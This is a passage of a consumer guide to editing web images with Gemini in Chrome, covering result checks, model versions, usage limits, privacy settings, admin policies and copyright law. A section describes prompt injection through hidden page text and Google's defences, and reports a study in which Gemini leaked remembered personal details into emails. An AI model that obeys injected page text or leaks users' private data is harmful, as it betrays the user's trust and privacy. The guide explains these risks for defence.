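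In the algorithmic reasoning part of *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), Pro again outscored Nano Banana 2, averaging 3.35 to its 2.49, while several other editors scored barely above 1. Chrome users will rarely need to illustrate an algorithm, but turning a page into a diagram is closer to these tests than recolouring a sofa is. Such a diagram can contain errors even if it looks clean and professional.

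### Checking a result

Open the edited picture and the original in separate tabs at the same size, then switch back and forth between them. Anything that has moved will seem to jump. It helps to look away from the requested change first, because that is where most people's attention goes. Google DeepMind's list of known weaknesses in the model card suggests most of these checks:

- Look at every face, including those in the background. Compare the eyes, teeth, hairline and apparent age with the original. A face can be convincing without still being the same person, and someone who knows the person is the best judge.
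- Read all the text, letter by letter. Small text is a known weakness and often comes out blurry at 1K. Long paragraphs are another. Check prices, dates and phone numbers against the page even if they look sharp.
- Check left and right. The model sometimes confuses them, so a chair requested to the right of the window may end up on the other side.
- Look at scale and perspective. Floorboards should run towards the same point as before, and the new object should stand on the floor and cast its shadow in the same direction as its neighbours. Google DeepMind describes the model's 3D reasoning as "still limited".
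- Compare products with the shop's own photograph. Count the legs, cushions, buttons and drawers, then look at the seams and handles. If the photograph shows only the front, the model has invented whatever the new angle reveals.
- Go round the edges and corners for changes that nobody requested. Plug sockets, radiators, skirting boards and reflections in mirrors are easy to overlook.
- Make sure that the edit has actually happened. Google DeepMind also lists "infrequent copying/pasting from user's input image", which presumably means that the model sometimes returns part of the original instead of editing it.
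- If you drew on the picture to mark a spot, check that the marks have gone. The model can leave the ink behind.

How carefully to check an edit depends on what the picture is for. A glance is enough for a birthday joke, but a seller who cleans up the background of an online listing photo should check the product closely, because buyers will rely on the photo. If the model has smoothed away a scratch on a second-hand table, the listing misrepresents the table, even if the seller only asked for a white background.

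It may not be worth asking the model to correct a minor fault, because each correction redraws the picture and can introduce a new fault elsewhere. A single misspelt word on a poster is often quicker to fix by covering it and retyping it in an ordinary image editor, which also leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

### Why a picture can't show that a sofa fits

A good-looking result is most likely to mislead when the edit involves furniture. The model can draw a sofa at a believable size without any measurements of the room. Even if the prompt gives the sofa's width, the model still has to estimate the room's size from the photograph, and it may well draw the sofa at a size that makes a pleasing picture.

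You can roughly check the scale of a sofa added to a photo of your room if you know one real dimension. Suppose the back wall is 3 metres wide and the sofa, drawn flat against it, covers two thirds of that width. The sofa in the picture is then 2 metres wide. If the shop lists it as 2.3 metres wide, the picture shows it 30 centimetres too narrow, which could affect whether a side table fits.

This works only if the sofa and the wall are about the same distance from the camera. If the camera is 4 metres from the wall, a 2-metre sofa standing 1 metre in front of the wall hides about 2.7 metres of it, because nearer things look larger. Estimating is harder still from an estate agent's photograph if a wide-angle lens has stretched the objects near the edges.

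Even when the picture shows the sofa's width correctly, it doesn't show whether the sofa is too deep to walk past, whether a door will still open, or whether the sofa will fit up the stairs. A tape measure is more useful than a prompt for those questions. Marking the sofa's outline on the floor with masking tape takes a few minutes and gives a much more reliable sense of the space.

The sofa's colour may also be inaccurate, because the model adjusts it to the light in the room to make it look natural, without information about how the real fabric looks in that light. A swatch from the shop is better evidence for judging the colour.

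The edited picture is still useful early on, for instance to see whether dark green suits the room or a heavy sofa makes it look crowded. Trying several sofas in the same room can cut a long list to two or three worth measuring.

### Newer models, and which one Chrome uses

Google has released two relatives of Nano Banana 2 since March. One of them, Nano Banana 2 Lite, came out in June and is built on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026). It is for developers who need many pictures cheaply. eesel AI's *Nano Banana 2 Lite pricing* reports that a 1K picture costs 3.36 cents, half the price of one from Nano Banana 2, and that no price is listed for anything larger.

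Nano Banana 2.1, released in early October, is the more important of the two for editing. *谷歌 AI 图像模型 Nano Banana 2.1 发布* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, described improvements in visual design, in keeping a subject's appearance consistent and in editing with a mask. Masks address the main weakness of Nano Banana 2 by marking the part of the picture to change, so that the model doesn't have to regenerate the whole image.

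In November, Google moved Google Pics, its separate image-making service, to the new model. Google promised edits more faithful to the original, fewer unrequested changes and cleaner text at nearly the same speed, according to *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026). Some unrequested changes may remain, so the checks above still apply.

Google hasn't disclosed whether Chrome has moved to 2.1. In July, when the assistant reached Britain, *Gemini in Chrome is expanding to even more desktop users* (Gangwar, 2026) still named Nano Banana 2 as the model for editing web images. 杨 listed products receiving 2.1 in October, including the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search and Google Ads, but not Chrome.

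Google treats pictures made in Chrome as the work of Gemini Apps, and the Gemini app has the new model, so Chrome may have received it at the same time without an announcement. But Chrome may not have it yet, because Google doesn't update all its products together. Google took almost six weeks to bring 2.1 to Google Pics, and in the spring it announced Nano Banana 2 for Chrome about two weeks after the model began reaching the Gemini app.

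There is also no clear evidence that Google has retired the older model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Google's change log for developers, has entries from 27 October to 3 December on the retirement of several models, but none on Nano Banana 2. That doesn't prove the model is still running, and a shutdown for developers wouldn't necessarily affect Google's own products. The same log shows that Google often redirects requests for a retired model to a newer one. If it did that in Chrome, the panel would look the same, and users might first notice the change when the same prompt gave a different picture.

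## Choosing between Chrome, the Gemini app and other image tools

Google offers the Nano Banana models in several products besides Chrome, and some suit certain jobs better. The Gemini app, Google Search and Google Pics have the newer Nano Banana 2.1, but it is unclear whether Chrome does.

### Google's own tools

| | Chrome | Gemini app | Search (AI Mode) | Google Pics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
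| Starting from a web picture | Right-click it | Save it, then upload it | Save it, then upload it | Save it, then import it |
| Changing one part | Describe the part in words | Mask editing | Mask editing | Pick out single objects |
| Finding earlier work | Recent chats in the side panel | List of past chats | AI Mode history | Probably files in Google Drive |
| On a phone | Android in the United States and India | iPhone and Android | iPhone and Android | Web app |
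| Model | Nano Banana 2, possibly 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Price | Free, within limits | Free, within limits | Free, within limits | Paid plans |

Right-clicking in Chrome saves well under a minute per picture, but that adds up for someone who wants to see a dozen property listings with different wall colours. If the photograph is already on the computer, Chrome has almost no advantage over the Gemini app.

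Under the limits Google published before May 2026, subscribers could redo a picture in the Gemini app with Nano Banana Pro, but free users couldn't. Google may have changed this since 2.1 came out. Pro did better than Nano Banana 2 at editing objects and combining pictures, so a subscriber who liked an armchair in a Chrome trial could repeat the edit in the app and then redo it with Pro. It's better to upload the original photographs for this than Chrome's edited version.

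The Gemini app is also available in places where Gemini in Chrome isn't. Google lists Germany, Sweden and Poland among the countries where its paid plans are available, so someone in Berlin can save a web picture and edit it in the app. In the United States, the app can personalise images using the user's Google Photos and other linked services. Google made this free for eligible users in June, as Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Gemini's smartest image feature is no longer locked behind a paywall*.

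Google Search offers the models in AI Mode, its conversational version. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Nano Banana 2.1 Now In Google AI Mode In Search* that 2.1 was working there on 6 October, the day of its release. Fraga (2026) reported in *Google leva o Nano Banana 2.1 para o Modo IA da Busca* that it accepts up to 14 reference pictures. That makes AI Mode worth trying for a room with furniture from many shops, although more references also mean more objects to check. Google Lens, the company's camera search tool, is handier when the object is in front of you, because its Create mode, added in October 2025, can change a photo taken on the spot.

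Google Pics gives the most control over the parts of a picture. Users can move or resize single objects, change or translate the text in an image, and update one region without regenerating the rest, according to The Next Web's *Google announces Pics, a Workspace-native AI image generator*. Some unrequested changes may remain, so users may want to compare the result with the original. They can open Pics at pics.new and import a file from their computer, Google Drive or Google Photos. In Google Docs and Slides, clicking an image gives access to the same editor on top of the document, according to 9to5Google's *Google Pics is Workspace’s new ‘pro-level’ AI image creator & editor*.

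At its general release, Pics was available to Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers and most Workspace business customers, according to Thurrott's *Google Brings Image Creation and Editing to Workspace*. By November, Gangwar also listed AI Plus, Google's cheapest AI plan. Pics is especially useful to employees, who can't edit web images in Chrome from a work account but can save a picture and import it into Pics if their organisation has an eligible plan.

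Exact sizes are mainly a developer feature. 杨 reported that developers can get 1K, 2K and 4K pictures from 2.1, but didn't say which sizes people get in the Gemini app or AI Mode. In any of these tools, you can ask for a shape in the prompt, such as "a banner four times as wide as it is high", and check the dimensions of the saved file. If a website needs a banner of exactly 1,600 by 400 pixels, it's easiest to ask for a slightly taller image and crop it in an ordinary image editor.

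### How many pictures a user can make

Google no longer gives adults a fixed number of images a day. In September 2025, free users could generate or edit up to 100 a day, according to 9to5Google's *Google details Gemini’s daily prompt and image gen/edit usage limits*. By the spring of 2026, Google had cut that to 20.

On 17 May 2026, Google replaced the daily counts with an allowance based on computing power. How much a request uses depends on the complexity of the prompt, the features involved and the length of the chat. Image requests use up the allowance faster than ordinary text requests. It refills every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit.

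| Plan | Last published number of images per day | Present allowance, compared with a free account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No plan | 20 | 1 |
| AI Plus | 50 | 2 times |
| AI Pro | 100 | 4 times |
| AI Ultra | 1,000 | 20 or 80 times, depending on the subscription |

Google's two Ultra allowances are 5 and 20 times the AI Pro allowance, or 20 and 80 times the free one. AI Pro cost $19.99 a month in September 2025.

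Suppose each finished picture takes four attempts. With the last published limit for a free account, the calculation is:

20 ÷ 4 = 5 finished pictures a day

An AI Pro subscriber would have got 25. These figures are only rough guides now, because Google hasn't published how many images the new allowance covers. Five finished pictures every day would take 140 attempts a week, and a free user might reach the weekly limit first.

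The best way to finish more pictures within the allowance is to need fewer attempts at each. At two attempts per picture, 20 images would be enough for ten finished pictures. Starting a new chat for each picture should also help, since long chats use more of the allowance. To estimate your limit, you could count the pictures you make before Google's warning appears, in a week when you use Gemini for little else.

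Google left the limits unchanged for people under 18, so a teenager with a free account may still have a daily limit. In Chrome, that limit would apply only to creating new images, because only adults can edit images there.

Images made in Chrome probably count against the same allowance as those made in the Gemini app, since Google attributes both to Gemini Apps. This isn't certain, because Google's explanation of the May change doesn't mention Chrome. Someone who reaches the limit in the side panel can try the Gemini website but may not get more images there.

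According to Google, the Gemini app warns users when they are close to a limit and, once they reach it, shows when the limit will refresh. They can then wait or buy a higher plan. If demand is too high, Google may restrict free users before Pro and Ultra subscribers.

Other Google products may still work after the allowance runs out. Google lists "higher access" to Nano Banana in Search as a separate benefit of AI Pro, which suggests that Search has its own limit. Image generation in Slides also has its own limit, which resets on the first day of each month. Google describes personal users' access to the Slides feature as promotional and says the limit can change without notice.

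Paying doesn't guarantee a stable allowance either. *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) reported on 4 December that Ultra subscribers were complaining of a reduction since the start of the month. One of them had measured a fall in the weekly allowance from about 2,200 units to nearly 1,300. Because that is one user's estimate and the complaints came from people who use Gemini for programming, it's hard to know how many fewer images a subscriber could make after the cut.

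Free accounts have also lost their choice of chat model. In October, Google limited them to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model (Mehta, 2026, *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans*). The Gemini app's menu now gives free users only an "Auto" setting (Li, 2026, *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*). This won't necessarily affect image quality, since Nano Banana is a separate model. But if the same restriction applies in Chrome, a weaker model may interpret the request, which is another reason to begin with "Generate an image".

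### ChatGPT's extension, Edge and other browsers

OpenAI has retired Atlas, its stand-alone browser built around ChatGPT, and now offers an extension for Chrome and several other browsers. The extension puts ChatGPT in a side panel, where it can use the contents of open tabs, much as Gemini in Chrome does.

Its features have mostly been for reading and routine tasks. When it came out in July 2026, it offered page summaries, explanations and task automation, according to *ChatGPT is coming for one of Google's smartest Chrome features* (Pal, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI added Side Chat, which answers questions about highlighted text, web pages and YouTube videos, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade*. In TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs*, it produced a structured summary of a long video about Spider-Man.

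In October, OpenAI let ChatGPT act in a user's tabs as well as read them. This requires Work mode, which can fill in forms, send messages and download files, while the ordinary Chat mode can only read them, according to *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026). *OpenAI升级ChatGPT浏览器扩展* (杨, 2026) lists OpenAI's suggested uses, which include comparing suppliers' prices and drafting emails but not editing images. The extension therefore probably has no equivalent of Chrome's "Create image with Gemini" menu entry.

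ChatGPT can edit pictures, and its image tool reached version 2.5 this autumn. The reliable method is to save or copy the picture from the web page and add it to a ChatGPT conversation. This takes about as many steps as using the Gemini app, so the choice depends mostly on which service the user already pays for and which results they prefer.

Work mode might be able to shorten this by downloading the picture and passing it to the image tool. The ChatGPT desktop app might do the same, since ChatGPT can see the page and download files in the app's built-in browser, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. OpenAI doesn't advertise either for editing web images. For a single photograph, saving the file yourself is probably faster than directing an assistant through several steps.

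The extension also works in Microsoft Edge, Brave and Vivaldi. 杨 reported that Opera users can let ChatGPT use their tabs but don't get the side panel. *Como usar o ChatGPT direto na barra lateral do Chrome e Edge* (França, 2026) gives instructions in Portuguese for Chrome and Edge.

Edge also has Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, which can create pictures from a written description. It's less clear whether Copilot can currently edit a photograph directly from a web page. An Edge user can find out by right-clicking a photograph and looking for an editing option, then asking Copilot to change the picture on the page. If neither works, the Gemini and ChatGPT websites accept uploaded pictures in any browser.

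### Which tool suits which job

Chrome is the best choice for a quick visual trial while browsing. An edit can show whether a dark wall would make a room look gloomy even if it alters some of the floorboards, and the user may delete the picture a minute later. It makes sense to stop after one or two attempts and save the rest of the allowance for a room still on the shortlist.

A picture for publication needs more control. Pics suits a poster or social media post, where the user may want to move a headline or correct a word without starting again. Camera Jabber's *Google enters the AI design race with Pics* recommends treating it as a tool for graphics and mock-ups, not as a rival to professional photo software such as Lightroom. If the picture has to be an accurate record of a person, product or place, an ordinary photo editor is safer because it can brighten the photograph or remove a speck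 of dust without redrawing a person's face.

For a batch of product shots, the number of pictures matters most. Suppose a shop wants new backgrounds for 200 photographs, at four attempts each. That makes 800 images. At the last published free limit of 20 a day, the job would take 40 days, and an AI Pro subscriber would have needed eight. A developer could run it through Google's paid service without those daily limits. At the preview price of 6.7 cents for a 1K picture from Nano Banana 2, the images would cost:

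800 × $0.067 = $53.60

With Nano Banana 2 Lite, at 3.36 cents, they would cost about $27. Someone would still have to write the program and compare all 200 results with the real products, which could easily cost more than the images. Testing ten photographs first would be sensible, including one of a shiny product and one of a label with small print. For a shop with only a dozen products, Pics is probably less trouble.

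A private photograph is best edited with a program that runs entirely on the computer, because all the Google tools described here send the picture to Google's servers. The basic editors that come with Windows and macOS can crop or straighten it and adjust the light. If the edit needs a model like Nano Banana, uploading the file to the Gemini app is better than opening it in a Chrome tab and using the side panel, which may share other content from the page along with the picture.

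## What Chrome sends to Google, and how to limit it

Each edit in Chrome sends Google the picture, the prompt and, unless the user prevents it, the rest of the page. What Google may do with this material depends mainly on whether the account is personal or belongs to an employer or school. On a personal account, it also depends on the Keep activity setting.

### What leaves the browser in one edit

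When someone with a personal account opens the panel beside a shop's page and asks to see a sofa in dark green, Gemini collects the prompt and the current tab's content and web address, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (last updated in October 2026). Google also collects the finished picture, technical details about the browser and device, and the user's general area, which it works out from the IP address or from a home or work address in the Google account.

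The page content can include parts of the page that the user hasn't looked at. Google warns that some of it "might not be visible to you". Someone looking at a sofa at the top of a page may therefore also be sending the customer reviews at the bottom. Chrome's map of a shared page also includes forms and tables, according to *Annotated Page Content (APC)*, a DEJAN video. Chrome blanks out password fields and removes advertisements and anything embedded from other websites, according to DEJAN.

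When a user adds an image to a prompt, Google also uses its Lens technology to identify what the image shows and read any text in it. If a user adds a photo of a desk to change the lamp, for example, Google could read the address on an envelope in the photo.

Each extra shared tab adds its content and address to what Chrome sends. The limit was still ten tabs in November, when *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews* (Rijo, 2026) pointed out that they can include retailers' product pages. According to Google, if a shared tab contains a Google Doc, Gemini may read the entire document from the user's Workspace account, including parts the tab hasn't loaded.

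Sharing also continues when the user moves to another page in the same tab. Google stated this rule for the ordinary Gemini window in December 2025, and its *Go Live with Gemini in Chrome* repeated it for voice conversations in July 2026. Someone who shares a shop's page and then opens their bank in that tab could send the bank page with the next prompt. It's safer to open the bank in a new tab and leave the panel closed there.

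Miranda (2026), in *Cómo evitar que Gemini te espíe y lea tus pestañas de Chrome*, objected in October that Gemini can read tabs without the user knowing. Google says the assistant "activates only when you choose to use it", by clicking the icon or pressing a keyboard shortcut. That addresses the concern that Gemini watches all browsing, but it doesn't fully answer Miranda's objection. Nacinovich (2026), in *Privacidad en la Web*, confirmed that Chrome still shared the active tab by default in October, so a user who opens the panel to ask about something else shares the page as well. The glowing underline on the tab may be the only sign of this.

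Google doesn't make clear whether Chrome sends the page as soon as the panel opens or only with the first prompt. On a private page, it's therefore better to change the sharing setting before opening the panel than to remove the tab afterwards.

### How long Google keeps the material, and who may see it

If Keep activity is on, Google saves the chat, any files the user shared and information about the websites they visited with Gemini. It deletes this activity after 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. In the meantime, Google can use it to improve its services, including by training generative AI models.

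Human reviewers, some of whom work for other companies, also look at a selection of chats. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to an outside company, but a face or a name in a picture could still identify someone. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

Google handles page content differently, logging it to the account "temporarily", without giving a period, and not showing it in the user's activity. It's unclear whether Google treats a picture edited by right-clicking as a shared file or as page content. Either way, the edited version is part of Gemini's answer, so Google presumably saves it with the chat. An edited photograph usually looks much like the original, so it's safer to assume that Google keeps a recognisable copy.

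With Keep activity off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train its models on them. Human reviewers may still see them if Google is investigating abuse or a safety problem. Feedback is the main exception. If the user rates a bad edit or reports a fault, Google can collect the last 24 hours of chats, including any uploads, and use them to improve its services. Feedback about one image could therefore include unrelated photos from other chats. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the related chats for up to three years.

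A temporary chat, where Gemini offers one, also lasts 72 hours, and Google doesn't use it for training. Google says it doesn't currently use Gemini chats to choose ads.

The terms for work and school accounts are stricter than those for personal accounts. The table compares the two, based on Google's privacy notice and its privacy information for Workspace customers.

| | Personal account, Keep activity on | Personal account, Keep activity off | Work or school account with a qualifying Workspace plan |
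| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How long Google keeps chats | 18 months by default | 72 hours | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with history off |
| Training of AI models | Yes | Only if the user sends feedback | Not outside the organisation without permission |
| Human review | To improve services and for safety | For safety, or after feedback | Not without permission |
| Who controls the history setting | The user | The user | The administrator |

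A work account doesn't guarantee the stricter terms. According to Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off*, employees without a qualifying plan come under the consumer terms, and reviewers may read their chats. The same applies to employees who switch to a personal account to get around the ban on editing web images from a work account. Their employer's agreement with Google doesn't cover those edits, even on the same computer.

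Even with a qualifying plan, Gemini in Chrome has fewer security certifications than the rest of Gemini. It doesn't have the ISO, SOC or FedRAMP certifications that many companies and US government bodies look for. Google's agreement for health data under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, doesn't cover Gemini in Chrome either, and Google automatically blocks the feature for customers who have signed that agreement.

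### Four ways to share less

A careful user could work through these controls in order, stopping when the remaining risk seems acceptable:

1. Stop sharing the tab. Remove it under "Show shared tabs" and check that the glowing underline has gone. This doesn't take back anything Gemini has already received, and starting a new chat shares the current tab again.
2. Turn off default sharing. In Chrome's settings, open "AI innovations", then "Gemini in Chrome", and switch off "Share current tab by default". The same page has a switch for precise location. Gemini still receives any tab or picture that the user adds, and Google can still estimate the user's location from the IP address.
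3. Turn off Keep activity on the Gemini Apps activity page, and delete old chats there. Google still keeps new chats for 72 hours and can use them to create anonymised data for improving its services. It also keeps the copies that reviewers have already seen. Some connected apps, including Google Workspace, stop working with Gemini.
4. Hide the assistant. Right-click the top of the browser and choose "Unpin Gemini", then switch off the system tray or Mac menu bar icon and its keyboard shortcut in the settings. This makes it harder to open Gemini by accident, but it doesn't delete any data or withdraw the user's consent. It may also leave "Create image with Gemini" in the right-click menu.

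Google's help page for the assistant describes no single off switch for an adult's personal account. Users can keep Gemini away from a private page by opening the page in an Incognito window, where image editing isn't available, or in another browser.

Turning off default sharing is probably enough for someone who only edits pictures of furniture and flats. They will then have to click "Add tabs" whenever a prompt depends on the page. Turning off Keep activity matters more for anyone who edits photographs of people or shares pages with personal details.

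These settings don't cover every AI function in Chrome. According to Google's *Chrome 145 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026), users can also choose to share the contents of open tabs with AI Mode and Google Lens, and administrators control this with a different policy. Someone who has restricted the Gemini panel should still check which tabs they are sharing when they use Google Search in the browser.

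### A private photograph behind a login

Gemini can read pages behind a login once the user has signed in, because Chrome copies the page from the user's own screen. If Chrome sent only the page's address, Google's servers would normally get only the login screen. DEJAN lists account dashboards, unfinished drafts and bank balances as examples of what Gemini can read this way.

A parent might sign in to a school's website and open a page that shows a class photograph, the children's names and a message from the teacher about one child's allergy. To remove a litter bin from the photograph, the parent might open the side panel and type, "Generate this photo again without the bin."

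With the default settings, Gemini can receive the names and the message along with the photograph, although removing a bin requires neither. Google also collects the page's address, which may be sensitive because some websites let anyone with a private sharing link open the album. Right-clicking the photograph doesn't reliably avoid the problem.

The parent can cut this down to the photograph and the prompt:

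1. Turn off default sharing and Keep activity before opening the panel.
2. Save the photograph and crop out anything that the edit doesn't need.
3. Open an empty tab, start a new chat there and make sure that the list of shared tabs is empty.
4. Upload the file under "Add attachments" and ask for the change.

Google still receives a picture of the whole class and keeps the chat for 72 hours. If the parent rates the result, Google may keep it for much longer. An ordinary photo editor on the computer would be a better choice. The other families may also object to the upload, whatever the settings.

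### Instructions hidden in a page

Sharing a page also gives the model text written by the page's author and sometimes by other people. A language model receives the page's content together with the user's request and can wrongly treat part of that content as an instruction, a weakness exploited by prompt injection. An attacker might write a command in letters too faint for a person to notice, or put it in a customer review on an otherwise honest website. Gemini can also read text inside images, so a picture could contain a command too.

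If the user only wants an edited picture, an attack will probably do little damage. The sofa might have a company's logo on it, or Gemini might recommend a shop the user didn't ask about. The risk is greater when the assistant can also send email, change a calendar or carry out tasks on websites through auto browse. A successful attack could then make it pass on private information or spend money.

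In the March announcement, D'Silva named three defences. Google trains its models to recognise known attacks. Chrome asks for confirmation before certain sensitive actions, such as sending an email or adding a calendar event. Google also runs automated attacks against its own system to find weaknesses, and sends out fixes quickly through Chrome's automatic updates.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains how Google protects tasks in which Gemini acts on websites. Google instructs the model that plans the task to prioritize the user's wishes over anything on the page. A separate model then checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so an attacker can't use the page's text to manipulate it directly. Another program scans each page for injected instructions, and Chrome limits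 which websites the assistant can use for the task.

For the automated tests, Google starts with attacks written by security researchers and uses language models to produce more. It then runs these on malicious test sites and measures how often they succeed. Parker didn't publish the success rates, so outsiders can't tell from the post how well the defences work. Google invites outsiders to look for security flaws and pays up to $20,000 for serious ones.

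Parker acknowledged that the planning model is "inherently vulnerable" because it has to read untrusted pages, and that the scanner can't catch everything. The assistant "will try to pause" for permission before making a purchase or sending a message, but this isn't guaranteed. Most of these protections apply to actions, so they do little for an edit that ends with a picture in the panel. The main check on those edits is the user's own inspection.

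Confirmation only helps if users read what they are confirming. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a study of what AI assistants remember about their users, shows that personal details can leak even without an attacker. In a proof of concept, Gemini sent emails containing details from its memory that weren't in the conversations. It leaked 59 of the tested details (71%) at least once, and the overall leakage rate was 31.9%. The leaked details included a home address, a person's immigration status and medical treatment after a miscarriage.

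That experiment involved Gemini's memory, not the Chrome panel or image editing, so its rates don't apply directly here. But the panel can send email through Gmail, and a user might well ask it to email a flatmate a description of a redesigned room. Google warns in its privacy notice that Gemini can share data with third parties unexpectedly. Google also lets eligible users view and delete what Gemini remembers, or turn memory off. Reading the whole draft before sending it takes a few seconds and would catch most leaks of this kind.

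### The flaw in the Gemini panel

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a flaw in the panel that could let a malicious browser extension take over the panel and use its powers. The flaw, CVE-2026-0628, has a severity rating of High.

The panel runs the same Gemini web app that anyone can open in a tab, but Chrome gives the app access to the computer that it doesn't have in an ordinary tab. In the panel, it can read local files, take screenshots and use the camera and microphone, because some of its functions need them. Chrome allows extensions to alter ordinary websites, which is how ad blockers work, but they aren't supposed to alter parts of the browser. The flaw let an extension with only basic permissions insert its own code into the Gemini app running in the panel.

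In Unit 42's demonstration, the extension could:

- switch on the camera and microphone without asking
- open files and folders on the computer
- take screenshots of any website that uses a secure HTTPS connection
- show a fake page inside the panel to trick the user into giving away information

The victim had to have installed the extension and then click the Gemini button. The attack needed nothing else from them.

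Unit 42 reported the flaw to Google on 23 October 2025, and Google released a fix in early January 2026. Chrome got its image editor on 28 January, so people with an up-to-date browser already had the fix when they made their first edit. Unit 42 described what an attacker could have done but reported no attacks on real users.

Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini's camera, mic, and file access* (2026) argued in March that the wider problem remains. Browsers have long kept websites, extensions and the computer's files apart, and an assistant that works across those boundaries lets an attacker gain more from a single mistake. Malwarebytes and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection against such threats, and the report from Palo Alto's Unit 42 recommends the company's own browser. But Google reproduced the flaw before fixing it, so its existence isn't in doubt.

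Users can reduce their risk by restarting Chrome when an update is waiting and removing extensions they no longer need. An extension that was safe when installed can become dangerous later. Unit 42 has seen criminals buy or hijack legitimate extensions and then send malicious updates to everyone who has them.

### Settings for employers and schools

An organisation can switch off Gemini in Chrome alone or Gemini as a whole. Google (2025) described these two settings when it introduced Gemini in Chrome to Workspace customers, and both must be on for an employee to use it. The table also includes two settings that affect the default and the storage of chats.

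| Setting | Default | What changing it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini app service | On | "Off" removes the Gemini website, the phone apps and Gemini in Chrome |
| GeminiSettings | 0 (allowed) | 1 removes Gemini in Chrome but leaves the website and phone apps |
| GenAiDefaultSettings | Features allowed, without using data to improve AI models, for Workspace and cloud-managed browsers | 2 changes the default for GeminiSettings to "not allowed" |
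| Gemini conversation history | On, with deletion after 18 months | "Off" reduces storage to a maximum of 72 hours |

To block only the browser assistant, an administrator opens "Devices", "Chrome" and "Settings" in Google's Admin console, finds "Gemini integrations" under "Generative AI", and chooses not to allow them. Changes usually take effect within minutes but can take up to 24 hours, according to Google's *Gemini in Chrome*. Administrators can apply the setting to everyone or only to certain groups, such as a department that handles medical records.

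Google lists no separate switch for the panel's image functions. Its list of Chrome AI policies includes "AI image editing in Gallery" and "Inline image generation", but both apply to ChromeOS functions, not the side panel's editor. To stop employees from creating images in the panel, an organisation therefore has to turn off Gemini in Chrome altogether.

The Gemini app service setting governs the organisation's own accounts, so it probably won't stop an employee who signs in to Chrome with a personal one. Administrators can apply GeminiSettings to the browsers they manage as well as to user accounts, which should cover personal accounts on company computers. They may want to test this with a personal account on one machine.

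Turning off Gemini in Chrome doesn't stop employees from sharing tabs with AI Mode or Lens. Administrators can block this sharing by setting SearchContentSharingSettings to 1. They may also want to check whether Gemini is turned on for employees without a qualifying Workspace licence. This option is off by default, and turning it on puts those employees under the consumer terms, which include human review of their chats.

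## Using and labelling an edited picture lawfully

The pictures people edit in Chrome usually belong to someone else. Gemini app users often upload their own photographs, but Chrome offers "Create image with Gemini" on pictures from shops, news sites and strangers' profiles. The user may need permission from the copyright owner, who is often the photographer, and separate permission from anyone in the picture.

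### Google's terms and filters

On its help page for the feature, Google leaves it to the user to get both permissions and advises discretion before publishing or relying on a result. Its Prohibited Use Policy bans intimate images of people who haven't consented, impersonation meant to deceive, and presenting AI output as purely human work in order to deceive.

Google also screens pictures automatically. Its *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini may remove an image if its systems detect a possible violation. Google DeepMind's model card lists what Nano Banana 2's safety policies aim to prevent, including sexually explicit material, child sexual abuse, hate speech, harassment and dangerous content. The list includes neither copyright nor the consent of the person shown, so Gemini may produce a picture that would be unlawful to publish. The right-click entry doesn't indicate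 permission to use a picture either, since Google doesn't claim to check licences.

A refusal also doesn't show that an edit is unlawful. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, developers complained that the filter was blocking ordinary fashion pictures, including sleepwear. One was building a virtual try-on tool for clothes.

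### A shop's photograph, altered for private use

Someone who recolours a shop's photograph of a sofa to see it in green is copying the photograph, even if they show the result to nobody. In Canada, India and New Zealand, copying a substantial part of a photograph needs permission unless an exception applies. The model redraws every pixel, but this probably still counts as copying because the new picture keeps the composition, lighting and angle of the old one.

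India has the clearest exception. Section 52 of its Copyright Act 1957 permits fair dealing with a work for "private or personal use, including research", and editing a picture of a sofa to see it in another colour fits that description well.

One of Canada's two routes is section 29.22 of the Copyright Act, which lets individuals copy a work for their own private purposes if they obtained the source copy legally, didn't break a digital lock and don't give the new copy away. It isn't settled whether viewing a public web page counts as obtaining a copy. Emailing the picture of the green sofa to a flatmate would probably fall outside this exception.

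Canadian law also allows fair dealing for research. In a 2012 case between the music rights body SOCAN and Bell Canada, the Supreme Court held that listening to short previews before buying a song counts as research. Someone deciding whether to buy a sofa is in a similar position, although the case concerned unaltered music clips.

New Zealand's Copyright Act 1994 has no general exception for private use. It permits fair dealing for research or private study, but it's uncertain whether a court there would read "research" as generously as the Canadian court did. The user could also argue that a shop publishing pictures of its sofas accepts that customers will use the pictures to choose a sofa.

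A shop has little reason to sue a possible customer over a picture that never leaves the side panel. The risk rises if the user posts the picture, especially to sell something. Someone selling a second-hand sofa should photograph that sofa, because the shop owns its photograph, which shows a different, newer one.

### A photographer's picture, altered and published

Suppose someone finds a landscape photo on a photographer's website, turns the midday sky into a sunset and publishes the result. A café that uses the edited picture on a poster needs the photographer's permission in all three countries. A personal post on social media is a harder case, and the three countries' laws differ more on it.

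Canada is the most permissive. Section 29.21 of its Copyright Act lets an individual use a published work to create a new one and share it online, on these conditions:

- The purpose is solely non-commercial.
- The person names the source where that is reasonable.
- The person has reasonable grounds to think that the source was not itself an infringing copy.
- The new work doesn't substantially harm the market for the original.

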